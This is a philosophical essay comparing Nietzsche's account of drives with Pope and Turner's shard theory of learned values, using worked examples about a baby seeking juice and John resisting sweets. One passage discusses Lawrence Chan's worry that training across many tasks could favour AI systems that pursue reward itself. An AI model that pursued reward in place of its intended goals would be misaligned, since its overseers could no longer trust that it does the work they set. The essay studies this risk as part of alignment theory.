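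By then her brain has also learned, through prediction alone, what tends to happen when she moves in various ways. Planning needs only a small addition, such as a rule that favours any movement she expects to bring a pouch into view. When the rule works, reward strengthens it too. Several such rules in a row can take her across the room and eventually to the kitchen, where she has not seen any juice today but is likely to find some.

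Pope and Turner call each of these rules a *subshard*, a shard component that activates in its own context. The reflex to grab, the turn and the search of the kitchen are all subshards of the baby's juice shard. Their mechanisms have little in common, but they belong to the same shard because drinking juice reinforced all of them and they all tend to result in the baby drinking juice.

On Katsafanas's account, an aim unites the various things a drive makes a person do, and the drive's object can change. A shard instead gets its unity from a shared past, and its objects can change only as far as its learned rules happen to generalise. If juice disappeared from the shops, someone with a drive toward sweet things would look for something else sweet. The baby's juice shard would lead her to lemonade only if her brain represented lemonade as similar enough to juice to activate some of the same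 subshards. The two theories may often predict the same behaviour, but shard theory predicts more cases in which a person deprived of one object does not seek a substitute.

### Why the baby seeks juice and not reward

Pope and Turner deny that the juice shard steers the baby toward sugar reward, even though sugar reward made the shard. Their reason is the one Turner gave for the trash-picking robot. When the baby drank, the computations that had just been active were about pouches, arms and turning around, not about her reward circuit, which she knew nothing about. In the metaphor of *Reward is not the optimization target*, reward "chisels" patterns of thought into the learner, and those patterns need not be about reward.

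We can check this reasoning with the rule that trained the robot, by giving the baby two weights. Let J be 1 when she represents juice within reach and 0 otherwise. Let R be 1 when she represents an action as setting off her reward circuit and 0 otherwise. She performs the action with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·J + b·R))),

and after a rewarded action the weights change to

new a = a + r · (1 − p) · J,
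new b = b + r · (1 − p) · R.

Both weights start at 0. The young baby has no concept of a reward circuit, so R = 0. One sip with r = 1 raises a to 0.5, but b stays at 0 however many pouches she drinks.

Now suppose she grows up, learns some neuroscience, and drinks while thinking about the effect on her reward circuit. Then J and R are both 1, p is 0.62, and each weight rises by 0.38, to 0.88 for juice and 0.38 for reward. The argument therefore depends on what the learner was thinking when the reward came, so it works well for babies but less well for a learner that understands its own training from an early stage.

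Pope and Turner use the argument to explain why most people do not want to *wirehead*, or stimulate their own reward circuits directly, for example through a wire in the brain. An adult who likes juice may understand that the wire would produce more reward than any drink. But her juice shard favours plans on which she drinks juice, and she can foresee that she would drink very little of it with the wire, so the shard counts against getting one.

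Shard theory should predict the result of a rat experiment that seems to be a counterexample to it. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?*, an essay that compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, describes rats that could press a lever to send current into a brain region called the septum. They pressed it until they were exhausted and ignored food and water even when starving. According to the theory, each press strengthened pressing because it brought reward. The theory's claim concerns a learner that has never pressed the lever but knows what it does. Many people are in this position with cocaine, which they never try because they expect it to be intensely rewarding and to make them want more.

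Lawrence Chan, whose nine-thesis summary of shard theory the same essay follows, thinks reward-seeking is a greater danger than this suggests. Suppose that training rewards an AI system for thousands of different tasks. Pursuing any particular thing, such as picking up trash, will earn reward on some tasks and not on others. Pursuing reward itself will earn reward on all of them, so training should favour it. Turner's reply to arguments of this kind is that wolves with sniper rifles would leave more offspring than other wolves, but evolution has never produced one, because selection can favour only traits that arise and no series of mutations leads to this one. This is a good reply to the claim that training must produce reward-seekers. But a system that has read about reward already has the concept, and going from there to pursuing reward looks like a much smaller step than evolving a wolf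 with a rifle.

Another objection is that Turner's claim doesn't hold for every kind of learning. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question about the claim, cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. Some algorithms use a world model to predict how much reward each plan would bring, then choose the one with the highest predicted reward. People probably do something similar, at least when they deliberate.

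Even so, choosing by a score is different from wanting a high score. A man may choose a holiday by imagining several and taking the one that appeals to him most. If he only wanted the feeling of appeal, he would be just as happy to take a drug that made a bad holiday appeal to him. Pope makes the same point about the brain's internal assessments, which shape what people do, although few people would accept surgery that made them "extremely convinced everything's going fine". So a learner that plans by predicted reward may still care about the outcome itself. It may also come to care about the prediction, and neither Turner's argument nor Gwern's establishes which will happen in a given learner.

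### Thermostats and little persons

Pope and Turner write that shards are not full subagents, so the juice shard is not a small agent that wants juice, even once the baby can plan her way to the kitchen. A full subagent is a part of a mind that has its own picture of the world and does its own planning. They estimate that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a thermostat or a bacterium is. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees because a switch responds to the temperature. It has no representation of the room or the people in it, and it cannot look for another way to warm them if the boiler fails.

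In shard theory, some shards are simple reflexes, while others use the world model and the planner to pursue something over many steps. Both belong to the whole mind, and the juice shard only uses them. In a reply to a reader, a co-author of the essay guessed that even the most advanced shards would have no private world models, and said the essay had tried to avoid suggesting "a bunch of homunculi".

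These are the same little men that Poellner's and Clark and Dudrick's readings put into Nietzsche. Shard theory carries out Dennett's strategy more fully than Clark and Dudrick do, because its explanation ends in parts that a machine could replace, whereas theirs ends in commanding and obeying. The rule "If a pouch is in view, reach for it" does not presuppose that anything inside the baby understands juice.

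Shard theory also resembles Katsafanas's solution. He holds that a drive evaluates things only as part of a whole organism, and a shard can likewise steer toward distant juice only as part of a mind that remembers and predicts. Riccardi complained that Katsafanas does not say what the part and the whole each contribute. Pope and Turner outline an answer, in which the whole predicts what a plan would lead to and the shard makes some of those predictions count for or against the plan.

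One reader of their essay doubted that shards share a world model, because people remember different things in different moods. Someone who is upset, for example, more easily recalls the bad parts of his life. The memory that juice tasted sweet could count as a miniature world model, separate from the memory of adults who expected a "thank you". If so, shards have more of their own perspective than Pope and Turner allow and are closer to Nietzsche's drives. They still would not be persons, since a memory that juice is sweet cannot plan anything either.

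Shard theorists describe shards as if they were agents. Shards "bid" for plans, and Udell writes of coalitions of shards that keep rival shards from becoming active or from forming at all. On AXRP, Pope called such rivals "competitors" and "ideological opponents". This resembles Nietzsche's description of drives that know how to hurt one another. The talk of bidding is harmless, because saying that the juice shard bids for a plan just means that its activity makes the plan more likely, whatever mechanism combines the bids. The talk of rivals is harder to replace. A reflex cannot foresee that passing the sweet shop will activate another reflex. Either the shard that avoids the shop is a sophisticated one, which uses the mind's general ability to predict its own behaviour, or avoiding the shop happened to be rewarded in the past. Whenever a shard theorist describes a shard as scheming, readers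 can ask which of these is meant. They can ask a similar question about Nietzsche's drives, but he gives them no basic mechanism with which to answer it.

### Finding and counting shards

Chan broadly sympathised with the theory, but he objected that it has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding an agent's shards from a description of the agent. He was not sure how he would identify shards in a neural network or even in himself. He suggested that the theory's proponents look for a mathematical formulation, even a very simplified one, and try to locate shards in small networks. Later experiments on networks do not supply a precise definition.

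Pope and Turner's wording makes the problem worse because it refers to *similar* reinforcement events without saying how similar they must be. Suppose John eats chocolate at his desk and cake at his mother's table, and sugar rewards both. He might have one shard for sweet things, or one for chocolate and another for cake, or a shard for his mother's company that includes the cake. The definition permits all of these answers, so a claim about how many shards someone has, or whether two of them have merged, may depend on what we choose to count as similar.

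The definition also depends on how a circuit was formed. If engineers copied a trained circuit into a new network by hand, the copy would behave exactly like the original, but no reinforcement in the new network would have produced it. We could not determine whether the circuit belongs to a shard from even a complete description of that network's current state. Researchers can keep a record of an artificial network's training, but nobody has such a record for a person.

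Pope leaves such questions open. When Filan asked him whether the same shard can both suggest plans and judge them, or whether different shards do these jobs, he declined to say, because any answer would be "confabulating a framework where there isn't evidence to support it". This is honest, and early theories often have vague central terms, but it means that shard theory can't yet be wrong about many of the details. Turner has said that it may have been a mistake to call it a theory, and *Shard Theory* describes it as a research program.

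### The charge of unoriginality

One critic, commenting on the founding essay, wrote that almost none of the theory's true claims are original. The critic said that most of them had already appeared in work on predictive processing and in models that treat the mind as a group of agents, and that the new claims are mostly confused. The critic also complained that the new vocabulary makes it hard for AI researchers to find the older work and for people who know that work to contribute.

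Similar ideas existed before shard theory. Neuroscientists had already described how regions of a lamprey's brain send competing "bids" for control of its muscles. In 1999, Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced "options" in reinforcement learning, which are small policies that a higher-level controller can switch on and off. An earlier series of posts about subagents, on the same forum, included "habitual" subagents that follow learned strategies and do no planning. When its writer pointed this out, Chan agreed that these were closer to shards than to what he usually meant by a subagent.

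Pope and Turner started from neuroscience, so shard theory's agreement with what neuroscientists already knew about the lamprey may only reflect their reading. One reader thought the agreement made the theory more likely to be right, which would be true if they had reached the idea independently. Even if they didn't, the theory could still be right.

Chan's comparison suggests two differences between shard theory and most models of subagents. Those models usually treat the parts as fairly rational and often allow some of them to be inborn. In shard theory, shards need not be rational, but every shard must result from past reinforcement. The reinforcement requirement makes shard theory easier to refute, because an inborn, specific and complex human value would be a problem for it but not for most models of subagents.

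### Influences from above

*Shard theory: is it true for humans?* objects mainly that the theory describes only part of how people learn. The essay accepts that past rewards affect what catches our attention, and cites a 2016 experiment by Anderson and colleagues. Participants had to find a circle of a certain colour among others, and some colours earned them money. Afterwards, the colours that had earned money caught their eyes more quickly, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain's reward system. This is roughly what shard theory predicts.

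But people can direct their attention deliberately, as when a student decides to concentrate on a lecture. Neuroscientists attribute this to a different brain network from the one that makes a sudden noise or a rewarded colour stand out. Conscious thought can also stop an action that conditioning has prepared, as when someone reaches for the juice in the office fridge, realises that it belongs to a colleague, and takes water instead. Conscious thought can connect experiences from quite different contexts too, which could make a person's values less local than shard theory implies. The essay adds that most of the concepts in our long-term plans probably come from other people, through imitation and instruction, rather than from our own rewards.

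Pope's interview offers a partial reply. Since thoughts can be contexts, the thought of the colleague can activate a shard just as the sight of juice can. The brain may also reward and penalise thoughts directly, which the researcher Steven Byrnes calls "RL on thoughts" (RL means reinforcement learning). Pope drew an analogy with language models. Researchers trained a classifier on a few hundred sentences to detect positive sentiment in a model's internal activity, then adjusted that activity until the classifier gave a high score. The model began to write more positively. Pope argued that a learned part of the brain could similarly assess a person's thoughts and steer them while they are still forming.

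This shows that control from above is compatible with shard theory and need not involve a reasoner outside the shards. It does not explain where the standards of control come from. A girl who has never tasted alcohol might resolve never to drink because of something she read. A shard theorist has to say that past rewards strengthened her tendency to act on what she reads, or to picture herself as a certain kind of person, and that this tendency now produces the resolution. That may well be true. But if any thought can be a context and any past approval can be a reward, a shard theorist could give the same kind of account of almost any resolution, including the opposite one.

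## How one motive prevails over the others

A girl who has resolved never to drink is at a party, with a glass in front of her and her friends watching. Neither theory includes a self above her motives that chooses between them, so whether she drinks has to be explained in another way. Nietzsche explains it by the rank of her drives, and shard theorists by the bids her shards make for different plans.

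### Command and obedience

In section 6 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche writes that a philosopher's morality shows who he is, meaning the order of rank among his innermost drives: which rule and which serve. In section 19, he applies this political picture to a single act of will. When someone forces himself out of bed on a cold morning, he both gives an order and carries it out. But he identifies with the part that commands, and when his legs move he credits his will. Nietzsche compares him to a governing class that treats the whole society's successes as its own. In section 117, Nietzsche writes that the will to overcome an emotion is only the will of one or several other emotions.

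In this view, the drives also give the commands. If John refuses the chocolate bar, his drive to eat obeys his drive to master his body, and John says that he decided.

However, obeying involves more than losing. A wrestler who is thrown to the floor has lost without obeying anyone, while a soldier who obeys puts his strength at the service of someone else's purpose, often when he could easily overpower the officer. So Nietzsche's wording leaves it unclear whether a ruling drive is just the strongest one. Section 6 supports both readings. In Faber's translation, Nietzsche calls every instinct "tyrannical", which suggests rule by force, and says each would like to represent itself as the "legitimate master" of the others, which suggests rule by right. But he writes only that each drive would like to appear legitimate, and a drive that ruled by force could want that too.

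### Strength and authority

Clark and Dudrick take the political language literally. They argue that a ruler is stronger than his subjects partly because they recognise his authority, and that one drive likewise outranks another "in virtue of being recognized as having a right to win" (quoted in Mollison). A drive without this right may still win, as a usurper may take a throne. John's hunger could beat his drive toward bodily mastery every night for a week without outranking it.

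As Mollison points out, Clark and Dudrick insist that the order of drives is a matter of right rather than of causes, and reject the more modest claim that drives have both strength and authority, each supporting the other. Their view then faces the homunculus problem, because it requires drives to recognise a right, which is something persons do.

Ken Gemes, Brian Leiter and Riccardi hold instead that a drive's rank is its causal strength relative to other drives. Mollison calls this the Humean reading, after David Hume. Riccardi's version is the most detailed. He suggests that one drive dominates another partly by causing feelings that inhibit the other's discharge. If the sight of the bar makes John ashamed, and the shame stops him from reaching for it, then his drive toward mastery has dominated his drive toward eating without anything in John having to recognise a right. Riccardi adds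 that psychologists in Nietzsche's century commonly used words such as "commanding" as shorthand for many simpler causal processes.

One of Mollison's objections to this reading is that what a person values can differ from what he feels. A recovering alcoholic may strongly crave a drink without valuing drinking, and his commitment to sobriety can outlast and override many such cravings. If rank were only the strength of whatever he feels now, the craving would outrank the commitment whenever it was more intense. This objection works against a crude version of the Humean reading, but Riccardi can reply that strength may be a lasting ability to inhibit other drives, which a drive keeps even on an evening when it fails to inhibit them.

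Mollison also argues that no number of facts about a person's feelings can establish what the person ought to do. This is true, but a theory of motivation only has to explain why John treats refusing the bar as something he ought to do. Mollison thinks that purely descriptive facts are badly suited even to this, because values have a character of their own. It is not clear why that follows, since an explanation of why something feels binding doesn't itself have to be binding.

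Katsafanas (2014), in *Nietzsche and Kant on the Will*, gives a better reason to want an explanation that goes beyond strength. He imagines a bird that sees food and then notices a cat lying in wait. The bird stays away because its fear is stronger than its hunger. If a strong will only meant having some desires stronger than others, every animal with desires would have one, yet Nietzsche writes as if only some people do. Katsafanas concludes that a strong will is a capacity to decide on a course of action and hold to it. He cites *Twilight of the Idols*, where Nietzsche describes strength as the power not to react at once to a stimulus, and the *Genealogy*, where he admires the person who can keep a promise despite accidents and temptations.

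Katsafanas is discussing people's wills rather than the ranks of drives, so his argument does not show that drives have authority over one another. It does show that ruling is different from winning one contest after another. A motive that rules affects which other motives get to act across many situations.

This allows for a modest kind of authority. An elderly officer can command a company of young men, any of whom could knock him down, because they habitually obey him. Similarly, a drive with little force could prevail if other drives tend to subside when it becomes active. Clark and Dudrick would object that giving way is not the same as recognising a right, but habits of giving way would explain how a weak drive can prevail over stronger ones without requiring drives to understand anything.

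Mollison offers an alternative to both readings, taken from Leibniz, who thought that the same event can have two compatible explanations. We can explain the bending of light in water by mechanical laws, or by treating the path of least resistance as the light's goal. Mollison proposes that the order of drives likewise looks different from two perspectives. An outside observer sees that John's drives differ in causal power, while John himself experiences some ends as mattering more than others.

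On this account, a ruling drive can overpower a subordinate drive, so that the ruling drive's end becomes clearer than the subordinate drive's own. Or it can incorporate the subordinate drive, so that the subordinate drive's energy goes toward the ruling drive's end. Mollison suggests that if a drive incorporates its rivals for long enough, the feelings it produces become habitual and persist when another drive is dominant. That would explain how the alcoholic can care about sobriety during a craving, though Mollison calls the suggestion "exceedingly tentative".

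The distinction between overpowering and incorporating is useful even if one rejects the rest. The two perspectives do less to settle the dispute about rank. If the ranking John experiences always matches the causal strength of his drives, authority is only strength as it appears to him. If the two can differ, we still need to know whether the ranking or the strength determines what he does.

### Bidding for plans

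Order of rank is not a basic concept in shard theory. In Pope and Turner's account, an active shard bids for plans, meaning that it acts in ways that made those plans more likely in the past. The baby's juice shard bids for plans in which she drinks juice and perhaps against plans in which she does not. A shard can bid by bringing a memory to mind. If remembering the taste of juice has often led her to make plans that got her juice, reward has strengthened the habit of remembering it in similar situations. If picturing a juice pouch has never influenced a plan, her juice shard is no more likely to produce that picture than any other.

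Shard theory does not specify what form a bid takes, how much weight each shard has, how the planner works, or how the bids combine into one decision. The simplest guess is that they add up. They could also compete until only one remains, as in the lamprey, where one brain structure keeps every movement suppressed and releases only the one with the strongest bid. Or a bid's strength might only determine the chance that the animal follows it, so that weak bids sometimes succeed.

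In section 129 of *Daybreak*, Nietzsche raises a difficulty for adding motives together. He describes a person who tries to compare the consequences of several actions before choosing one. The consequences differ so much in quality that the person usually lacks "the scales and the weights" to compare them. Even when the comparison succeeds, Nietzsche thinks, it supplies only one motive among many. Habit, laziness, a trivial event that excites the imagination, or a small prompt from someone the person fears or loves may decide what he does, and he does not learn which motive prevailed, although he sees what he has done.

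A shard theorist can accept most of this. Bids only have to make a plan more or less likely, and any two influences on a probability can be compared by their effect on it, so John does not need to know how many units of pleasure equal a unit of health. Nietzsche himself describes the hidden struggle of motives as "a rising and falling of the scales", so he seems to allow that motives can be weighed against each other without anyone doing the weighing.

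### An illustration: John at his desk

The following example is only an illustration, with invented numbers. John is at his desk in the afternoon with a bowl of sweets beside him. He can eat the sweets, go for a walk or keep working. Three motives bear on the choice, and each gives every plan a score:

| Motive | Eat | Walk | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweets | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Health | −4 | 6 | 0 |
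| Work | 0 | −2 | 5 |

Each motive also has an activation, a number for how active it is at that moment. With the bowl in view, the activations are 1 for sweets, 0.5 for health and 0.5 for work. If bids add up, the total for a plan is

B(plan) = Σ activation × score,

where the sum runs over the three motives. Eating gets 10 − 2 = 8, walking gets 3 − 1 = 2, and working gets 2.5. John eats the sweets.

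Now suppose that health rules, meaning that its scores alone determine what John does, however active his other motives are. Walking gets its highest score, so John goes for a walk. Authority in Clark and Dudrick's sense would work this way if it were always effective, although they allow that a drive with the right to win may lose.

Suppose instead that the health motive rules by weakening the sweets motive. John thinks of his last visit to the doctor, the sweets lose their appeal, and the activation of the sweets motive falls from 1 to 0.2. The totals are now 0 for eating, 2 for walking and 2.5 for working, so he keeps working. This fits Riccardi's account of domination. The health motive has suppressed the sweets motive, but John doesn't take the walk it supports, because working has the highest total once the sweets motive weakens.

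This case also shows that "the strongest drive" can mean two things. If strength is only how many points a motive can add to a plan, health is weak, because it never adds more than 3 while the sweets motive can add 10. But health may be the strongest of the three if strength includes the ability to weaken other motives. The Humean reading is much more plausible in this second sense.

Mollison's incorporation would change the scores rather than the activations. Suppose John discovers a stall selling ripe pears at the far end of his usual walk. The sweets motive now scores eating from the bowl at 4 and walking at 8. With the original activations, walking gets 8 + 3 − 1 = 10, eating gets 2 and working still gets 2.5. John walks, mainly because he likes sweet things.

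Finally, suppose that a colleague takes the bowl away. With the sweets out of sight, the sweets motive's activation falls to 0.1, and eating gets only 1 − 2 = −1. John works, although no motive has commanded another. Shard theory explains this case more naturally than the others, because it treats context as a main cause of which motives are active.

| What changes | Eat | Walk | Work | John | Closest account |
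|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: all bids add up | 8 | 2 | 2.5 | eats | Bidding in shard theory |
| Only health's scores count | −4 | 6 | 0 | walks | Clark and Dudrick's authority |
| Health cuts sweets to 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | works | Riccardi's domination |
| The sweets motive favours the walk | 2 | 10 | 2.5 | walks | Mollison's incorporation |
| The bowl is out of sight | −1 | 2 | 2.5 | works | Context in shard theory |

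The results depend on the assumption that bids add up. If only the strongest bid counted, as in the lamprey, John would still eat when the bowl was in view. But once the activation of the sweets motive fell to 0.2, the strongest bids would be 2 for eating, 3 for walking and 2.5 for working, so he would walk instead of working. Someone who knew all of John's shards and how active each was would therefore still need to know how bids combine to predict what he would do.

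An observer could not easily tell the cases apart either, because John goes for a walk both when health alone determines his choice and when the sweets motive has come to favour the walk. To distinguish them, the observer would have to change the circumstances, for example by closing the pear stall. If health alone determines his choice, John will still walk.

### Six ways to weaken a drive

In section 109 of *Daybreak*, Nietzsche lists what he considers the only six essentially different ways to fight a drive that has become too violent. The list is more practical than his general talk of drives commanding one another, and it allows a closer comparison with shards.

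**Avoiding opportunities.** Someone who stops gratifying a drive, for longer and longer periods, weakens it until it withers. Shard theorists give a very similar example, a shopper who skips the sweets aisle so that the sight of sweets does not activate his sweets shard. John's numbers show why this can work. At the entrance to the shop, his sweets motive has an activation of 0.1. If he scores a route through the aisle as he would score eating, it gets 1 − 2 = −1, while a route around it gets 0, so he goes around. In the aisle, with the sweets in view, eating would get 8. Health can win the earlier decision because the sweets motive is only weakly active when John makes it. But thoughts can be contexts too, so if he pictures the shelves in detail at the entrance, he may activate the sweets shard anyway.

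The two theories differ on what happens to a motive that goes unsatisfied. Nietzsche writes in section 119 that a drive which finds no nourishment grows faint and withers after days or months, "like a plant without rain". Under the simple learning rule that trained the robot to pick up trash, a weight that plays no part in an action does not change, so a man who has avoided the aisle for ten years would find his sweets shard just as strong when he walked down it again. A real brain may forget, and some artificial networks steadily shrink weights that training does not maintain. But shard theory needs some such addition to predict that abstinence weakens a motive, whereas Nietzsche predicts it directly.

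A person may impose regularity on a drive by satisfying it only at fixed times. This gives him intervals of peace, and from there he can perhaps go on to avoid satisfying it at all. Shard theory offers a plausible mechanism for this. If John eats sweets only after lunch on Sundays, reward will strengthen his sweets shard only in that context, and eventually the shard may activate only weakly on Mondays. This requires his brain to treat the two days as different contexts and his unrewarded weekday cravings to weaken somewhat.

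Nietzsche's method of excess is to indulge a drive without restraint until it becomes disgusting. He warns that this usually fails, and compares those who try it to a rider who rides his horse to death and breaks his own neck. Shard theory also gives reason for caution, since every sweet that John enjoys before he becomes disgusted strengthens his sweets shard. The method could work only if nausea weakens the shard more than the earlier pleasure strengthened it, or if satiety temporarily weakens the motive.

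**A painful association.** The person connects satisfying the drive with a painful thought until one automatically brings up the other. Nietzsche gives the example of a man who is tempted to steal and thinks of how the people he most respects would despise him. This method has the clearest counterpart in shard theory, because both theories describe a learned link between a thought and a change in motivation. Suppose that whenever John considers eating the sweets, he remembers a humiliating remark about his weight, and the memory takes 6 points from eating. The total for eating falls from 8 to 2, so he works.

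Nietzsche puts under the same heading the stranger case of men such as Byron and Napoleon, who felt it as an insult that any single emotion should govern them, and whose pride led them to tyrannise over the drive. "I refuse to be the slave of any appetite", Byron wrote in his diary. The painful thought is that something rules him at all. A shard could have this effect only if the mind represents its own motives and which of them is winning. Shard theory allows such shards but gives no reason to expect them to be common.

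**Redirecting strength.** The person takes on hard work, seeks a new pleasure, or gives another drive plenty of satisfaction so that it uses up the energy available to the troublesome one. Nietzsche adds that a few people can encourage all their other drives at once, letting them "eat up all the food the tyrant wants". The example with John has no shared store of energy. If he becomes absorbed in his work and the work motive's activation doubles to 1, working gets 5, but eating still gets 8. In a simple sum of bids, a rival has to outbid the sweets motive, while in Nietzsche's account a rival can also weaken a drive by using up its energy.

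In general exhaustion, an ascetic weakens his whole body and so weakens the drive along with everything else, often including his reason. In the summed-bids model, this would not change John's decision. If all three activations fell by half, the totals would be 4, 1 and 1.25, and he would still eat the sweets. The method works only if a plan must reach some threshold before he acts on it. With a threshold of 5, the exhausted John would stay in his chair and do nothing. This agrees with Nietzsche's description, since the ascetic subdues one drive by losing much of his capacity to do anything.

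Avoidance, regularity and painful associations have fairly direct counterparts among shards. Excess, redirection and exhaustion depend much more on a body that tires and has limited energy, which is not part of the basic definition of a shard.

### The intellect as an instrument

Right after the list, Nietzsche writes that it is not in our power whether we want to fight a drive, which method we choose or whether it succeeds. The list is therefore not self-help from which a rational person can choose the method that suits him. Throughout the struggle our intellect is "only the blind instrument of another drive", a rival of the one that torments us. The rival may be love, a fear of disgrace or a drive toward rest. When we think we are complaining about a drive, he writes, one drive is complaining about another.

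Part of this claim is hard to deny, since nobody fights a habit without a motive, and in a mind made of drives that motive must come from a drive. But it doesn't follow that the intellect is blind or makes no difference. A reader of section 109 might learn a method he had never thought of, try it, and succeed where he had failed. The same drive would be opposing his habit as before, but his new understanding would have changed the outcome.

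Katsafanas defends a similar middle position by comparing Nietzsche with Kant. Kant held that a person who reflects can step back from his desires, so that they incline him toward a choice without determining it. On Katsafanas's interpretation, Nietzsche denies that reflection can suspend the influence of motives, because they continue to operate while the person reflects. But he agrees with Kant that the same motives could precede different choices, and he gives conscious thought a causal role, since it can change what an emotion moves a person to do. The mother in Murdoch's story, for example, was still jealous while she thought about her jealousy, and her thinking changed its effect.

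*Daybreak* contains support for both this view and the harsher one. In section 560, Nietzsche writes that people can tend their drives as a gardener tends plants. Constâncio, in *Nietzsche's Daybreak §560*, asks whether consciousness then has no effect at all, or whether it helps to define what we are and do without being an agent itself. Katsafanas thinks that Nietzsche changed his mind about the will after 1882. In the earlier books, Nietzsche assumed that a real will would have to be free of prior causes, and so concluded that there was none. Later he gave up that assumption and distinguished strong wills from weak ones. This would make section 109 an early and overstated version of his view. But Stern observes that the competing views recur from early books to late ones, which counts against such a neat division.

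In *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche even allows for something like an impartial intellect. He repeats that some instinct other than the one for knowledge has usually used knowledge as a tool, but he grants that scholars may have "some small independent clockwork" that runs without involving their other instincts. He means this partly as an insult, since it hardly matters to such a scholar whether he becomes an expert on languages or on mushrooms. Still, he concedes that a mind can investigate something without serving its ruling drive, at least when nothing important to that drive is at stake.

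Shard theory makes this concession much more general. Its shards share one planner and one world model, which learns mostly by prediction rather than reward. If John's brain predicts that the sweets will make him sleepy by four o'clock, that prediction is available to all three of his motives. The sweets shard cannot simply replace it with one that favours eating them. The planner is more like a shared resource than Nietzsche's intellect, which has to take sides.

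But the planner is not fully neutral, because active shards influence which plans come to mind. Even an accurate planner may therefore never consider the best alternative. With the bowl of sweets in front of him, John may carefully compare eating three with eating four and never consider eating none. The planner also cannot create a conflict between motives by itself. If every active shard favoured eating, John would have no reason to refuse, even if he knew exactly what would follow. Nietzsche's claim that only another motive can oppose a motive therefore also holds in shard theory.

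Better predictions would also help all of John's shards, but they would add more to the influence of those with long-term goals. He needs almost no foresight to anticipate the pleasure of a sweet, which comes within seconds. The benefits of a walk come over years, so his health shard can effectively influence whether he walks only if his planner can represent results that far away.

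## What a body adds: satiation, limited energy and one set of limbs

A person can weaken a drive through excess, redirection or exhaustion because people get full, have limited energy and eventually tire. This suggests two differences between human drives and an artificial agent's learned values, which hold in some cases but don't follow from the definition of a drive or a shard. First, a drive weakens for a while after a person satisfies it, whereas a trained network might pursue the same thing indefinitely. Second, a person's drives have to share one body, which a program doesn't have.

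### Sated but never finished

Freud describes a drive as a "constant force", unlike a stimulus such as the heat of a pan, which a person can escape for good by pulling their hand away. Katsafanas concludes that a person can sate a drive for a time but cannot eliminate it.

In Nietzsche's account, satisfying a drive has two opposite effects. It quiets the drive in the short term but keeps it alive over the years, because a drive withers if a person starves it for long enough. Shards clearly share the long-term effect, because reward strengthens them, but it is less clear whether they share the short-term one.

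### Discharge and stored energy

In the passage on dreams in *Daybreak* 119, Nietzsche writes that a drive wants to gratify, exercise and discharge itself, as if these were much the same. But gratification suggests filling a lack, as food fills a stomach, while discharge suggests releasing a surplus, as when a child runs around after three hours in a car.

In later books Nietzsche leaned toward explaining action by surplus energy. In section 13 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, he warns physiologists against treating self-preservation as the basic drive of living things, because a living thing wants above all to discharge its strength. In section 360 of *The Gay Science*, he distinguishes two kinds of cause behind an action. One is stored energy ready for some use, which he compares to gunpowder, and the other is the small event that directs this energy, which he compares to a match. On this account,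 the man in the shop queue would have arrived with the stored energy, and the cashier's distracted look would have directed it.

Nietzsche also thought this energy was limited. In *Twilight of the Idols*, he argues that nobody can spend more than he has, so a nation that uses its strength on power politics, trade and armies will lack it for culture. In the third essay of the *Genealogy*, he writes that an artist's work in progress draws on strength that would otherwise go into sex. One drive can therefore weaken another just by using energy that both need, even without opposing it.

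John has about sixteen waking hours a day and a limited capacity for effort, and an evening at the gym uses up some of both. Accepting this does not require belief in a special mental energy. Satiation weakens the drive that John has just satisfied, while fatigue weakens every drive that needs the same strength, including drives he has not satisfied.

### What happens to a shard after it succeeds

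Nothing in Pope and Turner's definition makes a shard weaker after it succeeds. Activating a shard uses nothing up, unlike Nietzsche's gunpowder, which burns up when it discharges. If reward follows, the shard grows, as when the rule that trained the trash-picking robot made each rewarded grab increase the chance of the next.

Human food shards have less influence on behavior after a meal, and shard theory can explain this because hunger is part of the context that activates them. Signals from the stomach and the blood reach the brain's circuits just as the sight of food does. Pope and Turner apply this to projection bias, the tendency to assume that one will later want what one wants now. Someone who shops for the week while hungry buys too much because his hunger activates his food shards as he chooses. After lunch those learned circuits are just as strong, but one of the inputs that activates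 them is missing.

When John sat at his desk beside the sweets, his health motive had to suppress his sweets motive before he would work. A large lunch could lower the activation of the sweets motive just as much, even with no competing motive.

A motive can also stop affecting behavior because the agent has succeeded and has nothing left to pursue. Once the trash-picking robot has cleared the floor, its camera shows no trash, so the weight has no effect and the robot stops grabbing. It may look satisfied, but if someone tips out another bag, it will start again at full strength and continue for as long as the bags keep coming. To find out whether an agent is sated or has merely run out of things to pursue, an observer has to keep supplying them.

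### Rewards that depend on need

Engineers can build satiation into an artificial agent by making its reward depend on its internal state. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) developed a general method for this in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature, water and other variables close to the levels at which it works best, called set points. In their model, the agent is rewarded when its internal state moves toward its set points.

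Suppose that h is the amount of water in an agent's body, measured in cups, and that the set point is 3. Let the agent's discomfort be the squared distance from the set point,

D(h) = (3 − h)²,

and let the reward for a drink be the reduction in discomfort,

r = D(before) − D(after).

From a starting point of 0, the first three cups lower the discomfort from 9 to 4, then to 1, then to 0, and the fourth raises it to 1. The rewards for the four cups are therefore 5, 3, 1 and −1, whereas a fixed reward would be the same for every cup.

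The designer chooses whether to penalise the fourth cup. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) notes that an animal that has eaten enough would not actively drive itself back to the threshold of hunger. An agent that minimises its distance from a set point has a reason to drive itself back whenever it overshoots. If the designer penalises only a shortfall, in proportion to its size, each cup brings the same reward until the agent has had enough, and further cups bring none.

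| Reward rule | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Squared distance from the set point | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Shortfall only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With several needs, Keramati and Gutkin's general formula is

D = (Σ |set point − level|ⁿ)^(1/m),

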